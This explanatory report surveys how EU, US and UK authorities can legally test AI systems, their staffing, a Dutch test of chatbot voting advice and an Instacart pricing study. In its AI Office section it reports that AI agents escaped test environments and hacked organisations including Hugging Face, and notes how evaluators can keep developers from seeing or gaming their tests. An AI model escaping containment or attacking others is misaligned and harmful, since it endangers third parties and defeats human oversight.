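In the EU, authorities' powers to test AI come mainly from two laws. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 sets out what market surveillance authorities may do about products on sale. The AI Act extends that regulation to AI systems in Article 74(1) and adds powers designed for AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk systems and giving the AI Office more of the supervision. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes in a marked-up copy of the Act.

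### National authorities in the EU

Under Article 14(4)(a) of the 2019 regulation, a market surveillance authority can demand documents, technical specifications and data about a product, including access to its embedded software if a compliance check requires it. Points (d) and (e) allow the authority to carry out unannounced inspections and enter business premises. A company that gives false or incomplete information about an AI system risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Article 99(5) of the AI Act).

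Article 14(4)(j) of the EU Market Surveillance Regulation lets officials obtain product samples under a cover identity, inspect them and reverse-engineer them. For a chatbot, the sample would usually be an account. Article 74(5) of the AI Act allows officials to use this power remotely, so they can open an account under an invented name and question the chatbot without visiting the provider. Civil society testers use test accounts in the same way, but authorities have a legal right to do so.

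Officials can also reverse-engineer an open-weight model or a phone app, but they need a company's help to examine a model that runs on its servers.

For high-risk systems, Article 74(12) requires providers to give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need it for their tasks. In the invented loan test, officials could see whether the checker had learned from past decisions that treated applicants with Turkish names worse. That would help explain the 8-point gap, which the consumer organisation could only measure.

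Article 74(13) lets an authority request source code only as a last resort. The authority must give reasons, show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and have found that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents were not enough. This restriction probably matters less than it seems, because the code of a machine-learning system often reveals little about how it treats people. The system's behaviour depends largely on its weights, which neither paragraph mentions. An authority could argue that weights are "data" under the 2019 regulation, but a company might well dispute that.

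Article 77 covers public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Originally, they could request a high-risk system's documentation themselves and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the July amendment, they have to get it through that authority, which must respond without undue delay but has no fixed deadline. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the lawmakers' reasons, these bodies keep any power other laws give them to question companies directly.

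If the body can't tell from the documents whether someone's rights were infringed, it can make a reasoned request for a technical test. The market surveillance authority must then organise one within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. A charity can't make this request, but it can take its findings to an equality body and ask that body to make it. In the loan case, the equality body would normally send its request to the financial regulator, because Article 74(6) puts financial regulators in charge of high-risk AI that banks use for their financial services.

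When an authority has good reason to think that an AI system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to check whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't act, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices. The higher figure is the limit in each case, except for smaller companies.

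### What applies now and what is postponed

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on AI practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Most enforcement powers, including the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models; the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
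| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring, credit and exams |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products with their own safety laws |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

Articles 74 and 77 are already in force, but their powers concerning high-risk systems have almost nothing to apply to until December 2027. Before then, providers also don't have to produce most of the documentation an equality body would want to see.

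Some high-risk systems will remain exempt even after that date. Under Article 111(2), the Act's rules cover a system that was already on the market only if its design later changes significantly or it is intended for public authorities. According to the recitals, a single unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company could launch a hiring program in November 2027, describe every later update as minor and remain outside the high-risk rules for years. An authority that disagreed would first have to find out what the updates had changed.

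### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the board of national representatives, in two situations:

- the information from the company is not enough to assess whether it complies
- the AI Office wants to investigate EU-wide systemic risks from one of the most advanced models, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel

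The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can require access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can specify how fast the model must respond, so a company can't obstruct a large test by slowing the connection. It can also make the company switch off logging to keep it from seeing what the evaluators ask.

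This is far more access than METR's investigators got at OpenAI, and it should make it easier to catch a developer that manipulates its model's answers.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared staff, resources or ownership. It doesn't have to exclude experts with such links, so it could still appoint them. If it did exclude them all, it might have few experienced evaluators to choose from.

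If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards under Article 93. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach.

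So far, the AI Office is known to have used these powers only to request information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. In October, the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

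The case could show how early in a model's life these powers apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. If it does not, the AI Office may have little power over a dangerous model until the company releases it.

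The July amendment also put the AI Office in charge of many finished products. Under Article 75(1), it alone enforces the AI Act against providers of two kinds of AI: systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, and AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The exceptions for the first kind include AI in critical infrastructure and systems that banks provide for their financial services.

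The AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the products it supervises, including buying them under a cover identity. Article 75a(6) also lets it order companies to give access to their AI systems, explain them and preserve data. Unlike the power in Article 74(12), this one isn't limited to high-risk systems, so the AI Office can examine an ordinary chatbot more closely than a national authority could.

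A national authority that suspects one of these products breaks the rules can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will. By then, the company may already have replaced the version that caused the concern.

### Consumer, data protection and equality law

Older EU laws already apply to hiring, credit and chatbot products. For infringements that affect consumers in several countries, Article 9(3) of Regulation (EU) 2017/2394 lets consumer authorities buy goods or services, under a cover identity if necessary, and then inspect, study, disassemble or test them. This power suits AI well. The authorities can also demand relevant documents and data from companies. Whether they have the same powers in purely domestic cases depends on national law.

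Consumer authorities have no express right to training data or to a company's help with a technical evaluation, but they often don't need either. If a company promises that its chatbot gives "legally accurate answers", officials can buy a subscription, ask the chatbot 500 questions and compare its answers with the law.

Data protection authorities can investigate more deeply under Article 58(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets them carry out audits, enter premises and obtain all the personal data and information they need from a company. This can include training data and records of individual decisions, whether or not the AI Act classifies the system as high-risk. They can also order changes or ban the processing of personal data, which may force a company to take a product offline, as the Italian authority's order did with ChatGPT in 2023. The maximum fine is €20 million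 or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A data protection authority can use these powers only when a case concerns personal data. It could examine how the loan checker uses applicants' details, but a chatbot that misstates a refund rule for everyone probably doesn't breach data protection law.

Equality bodies can examine discrimination directly. A 2024 EU directive gave member states until June 2026 to grant them the power to hold inquiries and obtain documents. However, member states can choose whether equality bodies issue binding decisions or only opinions.

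### United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, though not against banks. If it suspects a breach, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to hand over documents, answer written questions or give testimony. In 2023 it sent one to OpenAI, asking, among other things, about ChatGPT's false statements about real people. FTC staff can also pose as customers, as they have done for years to check funeral homes.

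Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the Federal Trade Commission to order companies to answer questions for a market study without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. Such orders can reveal internal test results that no outsider could get, but the studies are slow. In December 2020 the commission ordered social media and video companies to provide information for a similar study, and it published its report almost four years later.

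The FTC Act has no equivalent of Article 92, so the commission mostly relies on company records and what its staff can learn as customers. It normally can't fine a company for a first deceptive act, but it can impose an order, sometimes one that requires the company to delete a model, and seek penalties if the company violates the order.

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer laws and can usually issue similar demands. Texas has gone further with an AI law that took effect in January 2026. After a complaint, its attorney general can demand a description of a system's training data, inputs and outputs, the metrics the company uses to evaluate it, and its known limitations. But the law requires only high-level descriptions of much of this, and the company has 60 days to fix a breach before the attorney general can sue. The law bans discrimination only if it is intentional,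 so a difference in approval rates like the one in the loan test would not prove a breach on its own.

### United Kingdom

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can demand information and make test purchases in consumer cases. Since April 2025, it has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. It has a stronger testing power over the few technology companies it designates as having strategic market status. Section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets it require these companies to carry out a specified test or demonstration. When the CMA designated Google's search service in October 2025, it included AI Overviews but left out the Gemini assistant, so it could use this power to order a test of AI Overviews but not of Gemini.

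The data protection regulator can use an assessment notice under section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018 to inspect documents and equipment and to watch how a company processes personal data. A 2025 law added powers to require a report from an approved expert and to interview staff.

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has some of the clearest testing powers. Under section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023, it can require a company to let it watch remotely, in real time, as a service's algorithms run or are tested. The act applies to search services and services where users share content, so it can cover a chatbot that searches the web, but it has not covered many others. In February 2026, the government announced that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

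The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers write new safety rules and give authorities powers to inspect and test products. It covers only tangible products, so ministers could use it for a talking toy with a chatbot inside, but not for the same chatbot sold as an app. The AI Security Institute tests some of the most advanced models, but the government set it up without legal powers to demand access, so it relies on companies' cooperation.

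### ChatGPT under these laws

ChatGPT is a good example because OpenAI sells it to consumers, developed the underlying model itself and runs a service that now counts as a very large search engine. The table shows which authority would most likely investigate each of four suspected faults.

| Suspected fault | EU | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tells passengers they can't have a refund they are owed | Consumer authorities, by test purchase | FTC or state attorneys general, if OpenAI misled customers | CMA, by test purchase |
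| It invents a criminal record for a real person | Data protection authorities, led by Ireland's | FTC, by demanding records | Data protection regulator |
| It helps a user plan a major cyberattack | AI Office, by evaluating the model | No consumer authority with an express power to evaluate the model | No regulator with a clear power to evaluate the model |
| An employer uses it to rank CVs and it favours men | Equality and data protection authorities now; AI Act authorities as well from December 2027 | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Equality and data protection regulators |

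ChatGPT's wrong answer about flight refunds is the simplest fault to test but one of the hardest to assign to an authority. Only the AI Office can enforce the AI Act against OpenAI over ChatGPT, and it can already order access to the system. But the Act's accuracy requirement applies only to high-risk systems, so the wrong answer doesn't breach it. A consumer authority can easily reproduce the error, but it is uncertain whether consumer law covers answers about another company's flights.

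The Digital Services Act might fill this gap. ChatGPT must comply with the extra duties for very large search engines by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to assess systemic risks, which under Article 34 include negative effects on consumer protection. Thousands of wrong answers about people's legal rights might be such a risk, though a single wrong answer would not. The Commission can order access to databases and algorithms under Article 72 and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

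It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the designation rests on the search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, while many chatbot answers don't involve a web search. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. That reading is sensible, since users may not notice whether ChatGPT has searched the web. Because the question remains open, testers should record whether ChatGPT searched before each answer.

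The Commission enforces both the Digital Services Act and, through the AI Office, the AI Act's rules on ChatGPT. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, authorities can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Digital Services Act team might receive internal tests showing that ChatGPT helps with cyberattacks, and the AI Office would still have to request them separately. The rule protects companies from requests made under one law to build a case under another, but it also gives them a chance to delay.

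The CV ranking case would be difficult because two authorities would share it. A national authority would supervise the employer as the deployer, while the AI Office would supervise OpenAI. The employer might blame the model and OpenAI might blame the employer's instructions, so the authorities would need to test the model and the instructions together.

The refund case would be different if an airline built its own chatbot on OpenAI's model. Consumer law would clearly apply, a national market surveillance authority would supervise the chatbot under the AI Act, and the AI Office would supervise only the model. However, the national authority could not use Article 75(3) to get information about the model. That procedure requires the AI Office to supply relevant information within 30 days, but it covers only high-risk systems.

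## The staff, skills and tools authorities need

An authority's right to demand a lender's training data is of little use if none of its staff can interpret the data. Article 70(3) of the AI Act therefore requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant law. Few people know all these subjects well, so an authority needs a team.

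### What the work requires

| Task | Who does it | What goes wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Subject expert, data scientist | The authority follows the headlines and misses systems that affect people who rarely complain |
| Designing a test | Statistician, subject expert, lawyer | The test is too small, or measures something the law allows |
| Running the test | Data scientist, software engineer | The company recognises the test accounts, or the logs have gaps |
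| Reading code and model documents | Machine-learning engineer, interviewer | The authority has to accept the company's description of its system |
| Judging an outsider's evidence | Statistician, lawyer | A false alarm takes up months, or a sound finding goes unread |
| Defending a finding in court | Lawyer, and whoever ran the test | A correct finding fails because nobody can explain it under questioning |

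Choosing targets is hard because authorities often don't know which systems are in use. *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, notes that the public has only a limited overview of which recruitment software is on offer and which employers use it. Incidents involving AI also often stay hidden. An expert on hiring can supply some of the missing information by asking recruiters what they use, and a data scientist can estimate how many applicants each product affects.

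For the hypothetical loan test, a lawyer would decide which differences in treatment the law prohibits, and a statistician would work out how many applications to send. The team would also need someone who knows consumer credit to make the invented incomes and debts plausible. Otherwise the checker may reject nearly everyone, and the two groups will look alike even if the checker treats real applicants from those groups differently.

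Testing requires equipment as well as people. Officials need accounts that a company can't trace to the authority, which means separate payment cards, phone numbers and internet connections. They also need logging software and a budget that lets them buy a subscription the day they need it. To examine the weights of a large model, they need secure computers with powerful graphics processors, preferably not rented from a company they supervise.

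Documents contain only what the company chose to write down, so an authority also has to question the people who built the system. A trained interviewer may find out that the company's engineers started a bias test and then dropped it. An engineer working for the authority should sit in on the interview, because a lawyer may not notice when a technical answer doesn't address the question.

Evaluating someone else's test takes far less work than running one, and it lets an authority use testing that others have already paid for. A statistician could check a well-documented test in a few days, so evaluating tests is probably the first skill a small authority should acquire.

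In court, the company will have its own expert. The official who ran the test may have to explain why 500 answers to 50 prompts provide only about as much information as 91 independent ones. The authority's lawyer has to notice if the company presents a tiny test as proof that its system is fair.

Few cases need the whole team. *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems* (2023), an article by the British regulators' forum DRCF, distinguishes governance, empirical and technical audits, and notes that they need different resources. Roughly, lawyers and interviewers can check a company's procedures, data scientists can test its outputs, and inspecting its code requires engineers.

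### Staffing at the AI Office

The AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit just before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Eight think tanks and dozens of experts called on the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reported in September.

Other counts differ slightly. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office has grown quickly. About six months before the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, the German MEP Axel Voss put its staff at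 around 85, only about 30 of whom worked specifically on the AI Act.

More staff are due to arrive. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* described a plan to hire 53. The two figures may overlap. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) says the *New York Times* reported in late September that the safety unit still had only about 40 people and that the office was still building the technical know-how it needs.

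Whether 36 people are enough depends on what they have to check. The code of practice's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover at most about 15 companies. If each released a new model every two months, the unit would face 90 models a year. If its staff did nothing else, they could spend about five person-months on each model. That would allow a modest evaluation of every model or a thorough one of a few.

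But they have other work, such as investigating the agents that escaped from test environments, and the AI Office now also supervises finished products such as ChatGPT. Thirty-six people are clearly too few for that job. AI Founders expects enforcement to remain selective and driven by complaints for now, which would make findings from outside testers more important.

Funding more posts helps the AI Office only if it can fill them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written soon after August 2025, reported that at least two of the office's staff had moved to the UK's AI Security Institute that year. The institute had started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and the UK government had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Both bodies compete for staff with AI companies, which can pay far more.

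### Staffing in EU countries

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities and the authorities that approve certification bodies. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had clearly named both, according to the Future of Life Institute. Another 12 had partly completed the process, for instance by publishing a draft law, and six had named no authority. Germany has since passed its law.

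A count from September looks more complete. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), from the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre, lists 72 bodies in 30 countries (the EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Forty-one of the bodies are market surveillance authorities. About 67% of the countries divide enforcement among existing regulators, and 27% concentrate it in one main body.

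These figures are approximate. Ireland alone has named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, which suggests the count of 41 leaves out many of the smaller ones. The ADAPT Centre also classes the Netherlands as centralised, but a Dutch draft law from April 2026 would divide supervision among ten authorities.

The number of authorities also doesn't show whether they can test AI systems. France plans to give the coordinating role to its consumer authority, the DGCCRF. It has roughly 3,000 staff, which is large by European standards, but most work on other matters, such as misleading prices, unsafe toys and fraud. The number of people who could run the loan test would be a better measure, but governments rarely publish it.

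The Dutch data protection authority downgraded its rating of the country's progress on the rules and powers for supervising AI from "needs attention" in summer 2025 to "insufficient progress" the following winter. It blamed delays in naming and funding supervisors, and in developing the standards they need. As a future supervisor, the authority stands to gain from more funding, but the missed deadlines support its complaint. Civil society groups similarly warned, in an open letter published by the Austrian digital rights organisation epicenter.works, that authorities without powers and resources can't carry out their legal duties.

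### Independence from government

Even a well-staffed authority may hesitate to test AI that its own minister is promoting. In BEUC's *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024), a letter on behalf of 34 civil society organisations, the consumer federation asked the Commission to make clear that governments must not be able to give these authorities instructions. It objected to early choices in two countries:

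- Denmark had picked its Agency for Digital Government, which also carries out the government's policy on digital public services.
- Italy had picked its digital agency and its cybersecurity agency, whose head had recently been shown at a rally for the governing party.

Both countries went ahead with these choices. Hungary has since gone further by making a government minister its market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute.

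BEUC's legal argument is weaker than its practical one. Article 70(1) of the AI Act requires authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it doesn't expressly prohibit instructions from the government. The General Data Protection Regulation expressly prohibits such instructions to data protection authorities, so EU lawmakers could have written a similar ban into the AI Act. The Act is stricter about high-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and elections, where it requires supervision by a data protection authority or an equally independent body.

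If a Danish charity found that software used by a public office treated immigrants unfairly, it might have to complain to an agency whose main job is to get public offices to use more software. A government that keeps this arrangement could at least separate the inspectors from the staff who promote AI and publish any instructions it gives the inspectors.

### Ways to build capacity

| Approach | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
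|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Data unit of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority | Specialists work with investigators every day | Every authority competes for the same people |
| National shared centre | PEReN in France | Several authorities can use rare skills | Authorities may have to wait their turn |
| EU research centre | European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency | Experience with the largest platforms | It mainly serves the Commission |
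| EU testing support structure | Article 84 of the AI Act | Small countries can request a test | It depends on the Commission to set it up |
| Panel of outside experts | Scientific panel under the AI Act | Access to leading researchers | Members have other jobs |

British regulators have invested heavily in their own technical teams. The Competition and Markets Authority's data unit gives technical support during investigations, and the data protection regulator's AI and data science team helps with audits. By September 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom employed nearly 50 specialists in data science and machine learning, more than the AI Office's evaluation unit had three years later. These specialists had already tried out a method for assessing software that estimates people's ages, according to the DRCF.

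In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission set up an Office of Technology in 2023 to help its lawyers with investigations. In 2025, the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress that he intended to cut the agency's total staff by roughly 16%, from about 1,315 to about 1,100. These figures don't show how many technologists left, but a small team may lose a skill entirely when one person leaves.

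In 2020, France set up PEReN, a small government team, mainly of data scientists, that works for ministries and independent regulators. The team can write a tool for one regulator and adapt it for the next. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in 2023 as part of the European Commission's research service, analyses the algorithms of large platforms to help enforce the Digital Services Act. Its staff would be well placed to examine ChatGPT's search function, but a national authority that wants to test a local bank's software can't rely on them for help.

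Article 84 is meant for that situation. It requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". These bodies test AI systems at an authority's request, develop new test methods and give independent technical advice. A small country's authority could send the loan checker there instead of hiring its own team. But the article sets no deadline for designating these bodies and doesn't guarantee them a budget.

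The Commission appointed the AI Act's scientific panel in June 2026. Its 60 independent experts serve for two years and advise on advanced models, evaluation methods and cross-border market surveillance, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). National authorities can also ask them for help, possibly for a fee. If each expert gave two days a month, the panel would provide about as much work as six full-time employees. It is therefore better suited to checking a method or a difficult conclusion than to running routine tests.

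### One central unit or experts in every authority

The main argument for a central unit is that specialists are scarce. Suppose each of the ten planned Dutch authorities needs a specialist in discrimination tests for two months a year. That is 20 months of work, which two people in a central unit could nearly cover. If each authority hired its own specialist, all ten would spend most of the year on other work, and the authorities might not be able to find ten. A central unit can also reuse its tools.

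However, the two specialists can't handle four urgent cases in the same month. They may also know little about lending or hiring. A financial regulator would know, for example, that a lender may lawfully turn down an applicant with high debts.

The federation of German consumer groups, vzbv, proposed a central unit, or competence centre, that would run statistical tests, look for systematic discrimination and write expert opinions for other authorities. In a legal opinion for vzbv, *Die Einrichtung eines Kompetenzzentrums algorithmische Systeme im Rahmen der Umsetzung der KI-VO*, Roth-Isigkeit (2024) concluded that the German constitution allows such a centre if the authority responsible for a case still makes the decision.

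If officials can't follow the centre's reasoning, they can only sign what it recommends, so the centre in effect decides the case. Germany's Constitutional Court once objected to a similar arrangement, in which software supplied by the federal government limited what local authorities could decide about welfare benefits. Roth-Isigkeit therefore wanted every authority to have enough skill to handle simple cases itself and to be able to reject the centre's advice on difficult ones. The centre should act only on request and explain its reasons in a way officials can use.

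The opinion's support for the centre is unsurprising, since vzbv commissioned it. But its warning about dependence is persuasive and applies outside Germany too. If an official couldn't explain the test behind a fine, the company's lawyers would soon find out.

The best division of labour is probably to centralise rare and expensive work, such as examining model weights, and to give every authority at least a few people who can design simple tests and question complicated ones. Germany's law allows this, because the centre at its Federal Network Agency only supports the other authorities, which still decide their own cases.

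Authorities can also share knowledge without creating a new institution. The Dutch consumer authority, ACM, and the data protection authority are writing joint guidelines on customer service chatbots, and invited public comments until May 2026. The EU's AI Board, on which every member state has a seat, shares technical expertise between national authorities, according to the European Commission. Such exchanges cost little but don't provide staff to run tests.

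### The Dutch test of voting advice

The Dutch data protection authority showed in 2025 that an authority can do a lot with black-box access and a little outside material. It had seen news reports of people asking chatbots how to vote, and research suggesting that chatbots could be politically biased. It was particularly concerned about young people, because 11% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 used chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the whole population.

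The authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. As a benchmark, it used StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established Dutch websites that ask users about 30 political statements and compare their answers with the parties' positions. The test had three steps:

1. Staff used the statements to build invented voter profiles, each matching the positions of a particular party.
2. They gave the profiles to the chatbots and asked for the three most suitable parties.
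3. They checked whether the advice matched the party behind each profile.

Reports differ on the number of profiles. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) gives 200 for each party in parliament, while Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in total. The figures would be compatible if the authority made 1,500 profiles from each website, which is 100 for each of the 15 parties.

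The chatbots put one of two parties first in over 56% of cases, the far-right PVV in about 30% and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in about 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The test used equal numbers of profiles for 15 parties, so an accurate adviser would have put one of these two first in only about 13% of cases. Four parties, including the Christian Democrats, were almost never the first choice, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

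For one chatbot, the share of the two leading parties was over 80%. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025) didn't name the chatbot. Voters would have benefited from knowing which chatbot was the worst, and a regulator would have to treat each company separately to take action.

The authority could not explain the chatbots' advice. Its project manager, Joost van der Burgt, suggested that they pick a party that seems a safe choice for a given side of politics, and may fail to tell similar parties apart. Both favoured parties were expected to win the most seats, so the chatbots may have recommended them because their names were familiar. But the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

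When a model searches the web, the cause is even harder to identify. *Polistemics* (2026), which tested three models on the German and Dutch elections of 2025, points out that earlier studies never separated a model's own behaviour from the effect of the sources it retrieved. It also notes that regulators have no standard audit for chatbots as sources of election information, so the Dutch authority had to design its own.

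The design was good at detecting a preference for certain parties, because the authority knew which party each profile should lead to. It was less realistic about how people use chatbots, since few voters will type in their views on 30 statements and most don't agree with one party on everything. The test also compared chatbots with specialised voting websites, although some people who ask a chatbot would otherwise use no voting aid.

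*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026), a later German study, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election and compared its recommendations with their votes. For a slim majority, Gemini recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had chosen. The improvement was greater among people with less education or less interest in politics. Just over 10% risked ending up with a worse match.

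The study considered only tax, immigration and climate policy, though people also vote for other reasons. It also found a skew similar to the Dutch one. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever suggested two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Danish researchers also found that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). Gemini's advice could therefore help many individual voters and still give some parties an unfair advantage.

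The Dutch authority published its results eight days before the election. It warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies to stop their chatbots from giving it, but it did not fine the companies. The test had used invented people, so it didn't show that the companies had misused anyone's personal data. The authority also argued that AI systems that give voting advice should start to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

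Companies will still have a defence once those requirements apply, because the high-risk category covers AI intended to influence how people vote. OpenAI could argue that it never intended ChatGPT for that purpose. This would be harder to argue for a website that builds a voting aid on a chatbot, such as the Dutch site keus.nl, which runs on Claude. In answers to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government said that such tools remain unreliable even under very strict instructions, and that it was examining whether it should help safeguard their quality.

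If the authority repeated the test before a future election, it would most likely have to send any AI Act case against the four companies to the AI Office. For ChatGPT, the Commission could also use the Digital Services Act. Neither procedure is likely to finish in eight days, so the authority would need to test months before the vote and again shortly before it. The second test should take much less work because the profiles and scripts already exist.

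## What happened after tests reached authorities

Between 2021 and 2026, outsiders' tests of a grocery app, talking toys, job advertisements and a welfare agency's fraud model reached public authorities. The app, the toys and the fraud model all changed, although no authority is known to have ruled that the companies or the agency had broken the law. In the job advertisement case, two authorities found discrimination, but the company is not known to have changed its system in response.

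### Instacart's price tests

Instacart sells groceries from other companies' shops through its app. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose AI software shows shoppers different prices to see how they react. Consumer Reports, the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative and the non-profit newsroom More Perfect Union wanted to know how much these prices differed.

Five tests took place in September 2025, at two Target and three Safeway stores in four cities. In four of the tests, volunteers joined a video call, chose the same store in the app and filled their baskets with the same 18 to 20 items. They then sent in screenshots of the prices without buying anything. The fifth group did the same together in a conference room, and its results were indistinguishable from the others.

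Of the 437 volunteers, only 193 sent screenshots the researchers could use. Most of the others had missed an item, picked the wrong size or had trouble with the app. These problems have little to do with the prices people saw, so leaving these volunteers out probably didn't distort the results much.

Groundwork Collaborative reported that 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A box of crackers at a Seattle Safeway, for example, cost between $3.99 and $4.89. Shoppers also fell into distinct groups. At the Target in Saint Paul, nearly everyone belonged to one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for each item. A random glitch is unlikely to produce that pattern, and Instacart confirmed that it was running price experiments.

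Instacart objected most strongly to an estimate that the price differences could cost a family $1,200 a year. Basket totals had varied by about 7% on average, and the researchers applied that percentage to $17,424, Instacart's own figure for what a household of four spends in a year. In *The Truth About Pricing Tests on Instacart*, Instacart criticised the researchers for projecting a full year's cost from short, randomised tests.

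Instacart was right to object to the $1,200 estimate. A family would pay that much extra only if it always saw the higher prices and the family it was compared with always saw the lower ones. If the software assigns prices to shoppers at random, most of the difference evens out over a year. The researchers wrote in their summary that the gap "could translate into a cost swing", but they wrote later in the report that an affected household "will spend roughly an extra $1,200". Their other findings did not depend on this estimate, and including it made the report easier for Instacart to criticize.

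Instacart also rejected the label "surveillance pricing", which means using personal data to decide what each customer pays. The evidence mostly supports Instacart here too, because the test showed that prices differed but not that they were based on personal data. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and, for some shoppers, past use of Instacart, and found no meaningful differences, though a sample of 193 people could miss a small effect. Instacart acknowledged that food brands may use data on shoppers' behaviour for discounts.

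Requests for comment also revealed how Instacart priced Target's goods, which the test could not have shown. Instacart told the researchers that retailers set and control their own prices. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart, and Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge.

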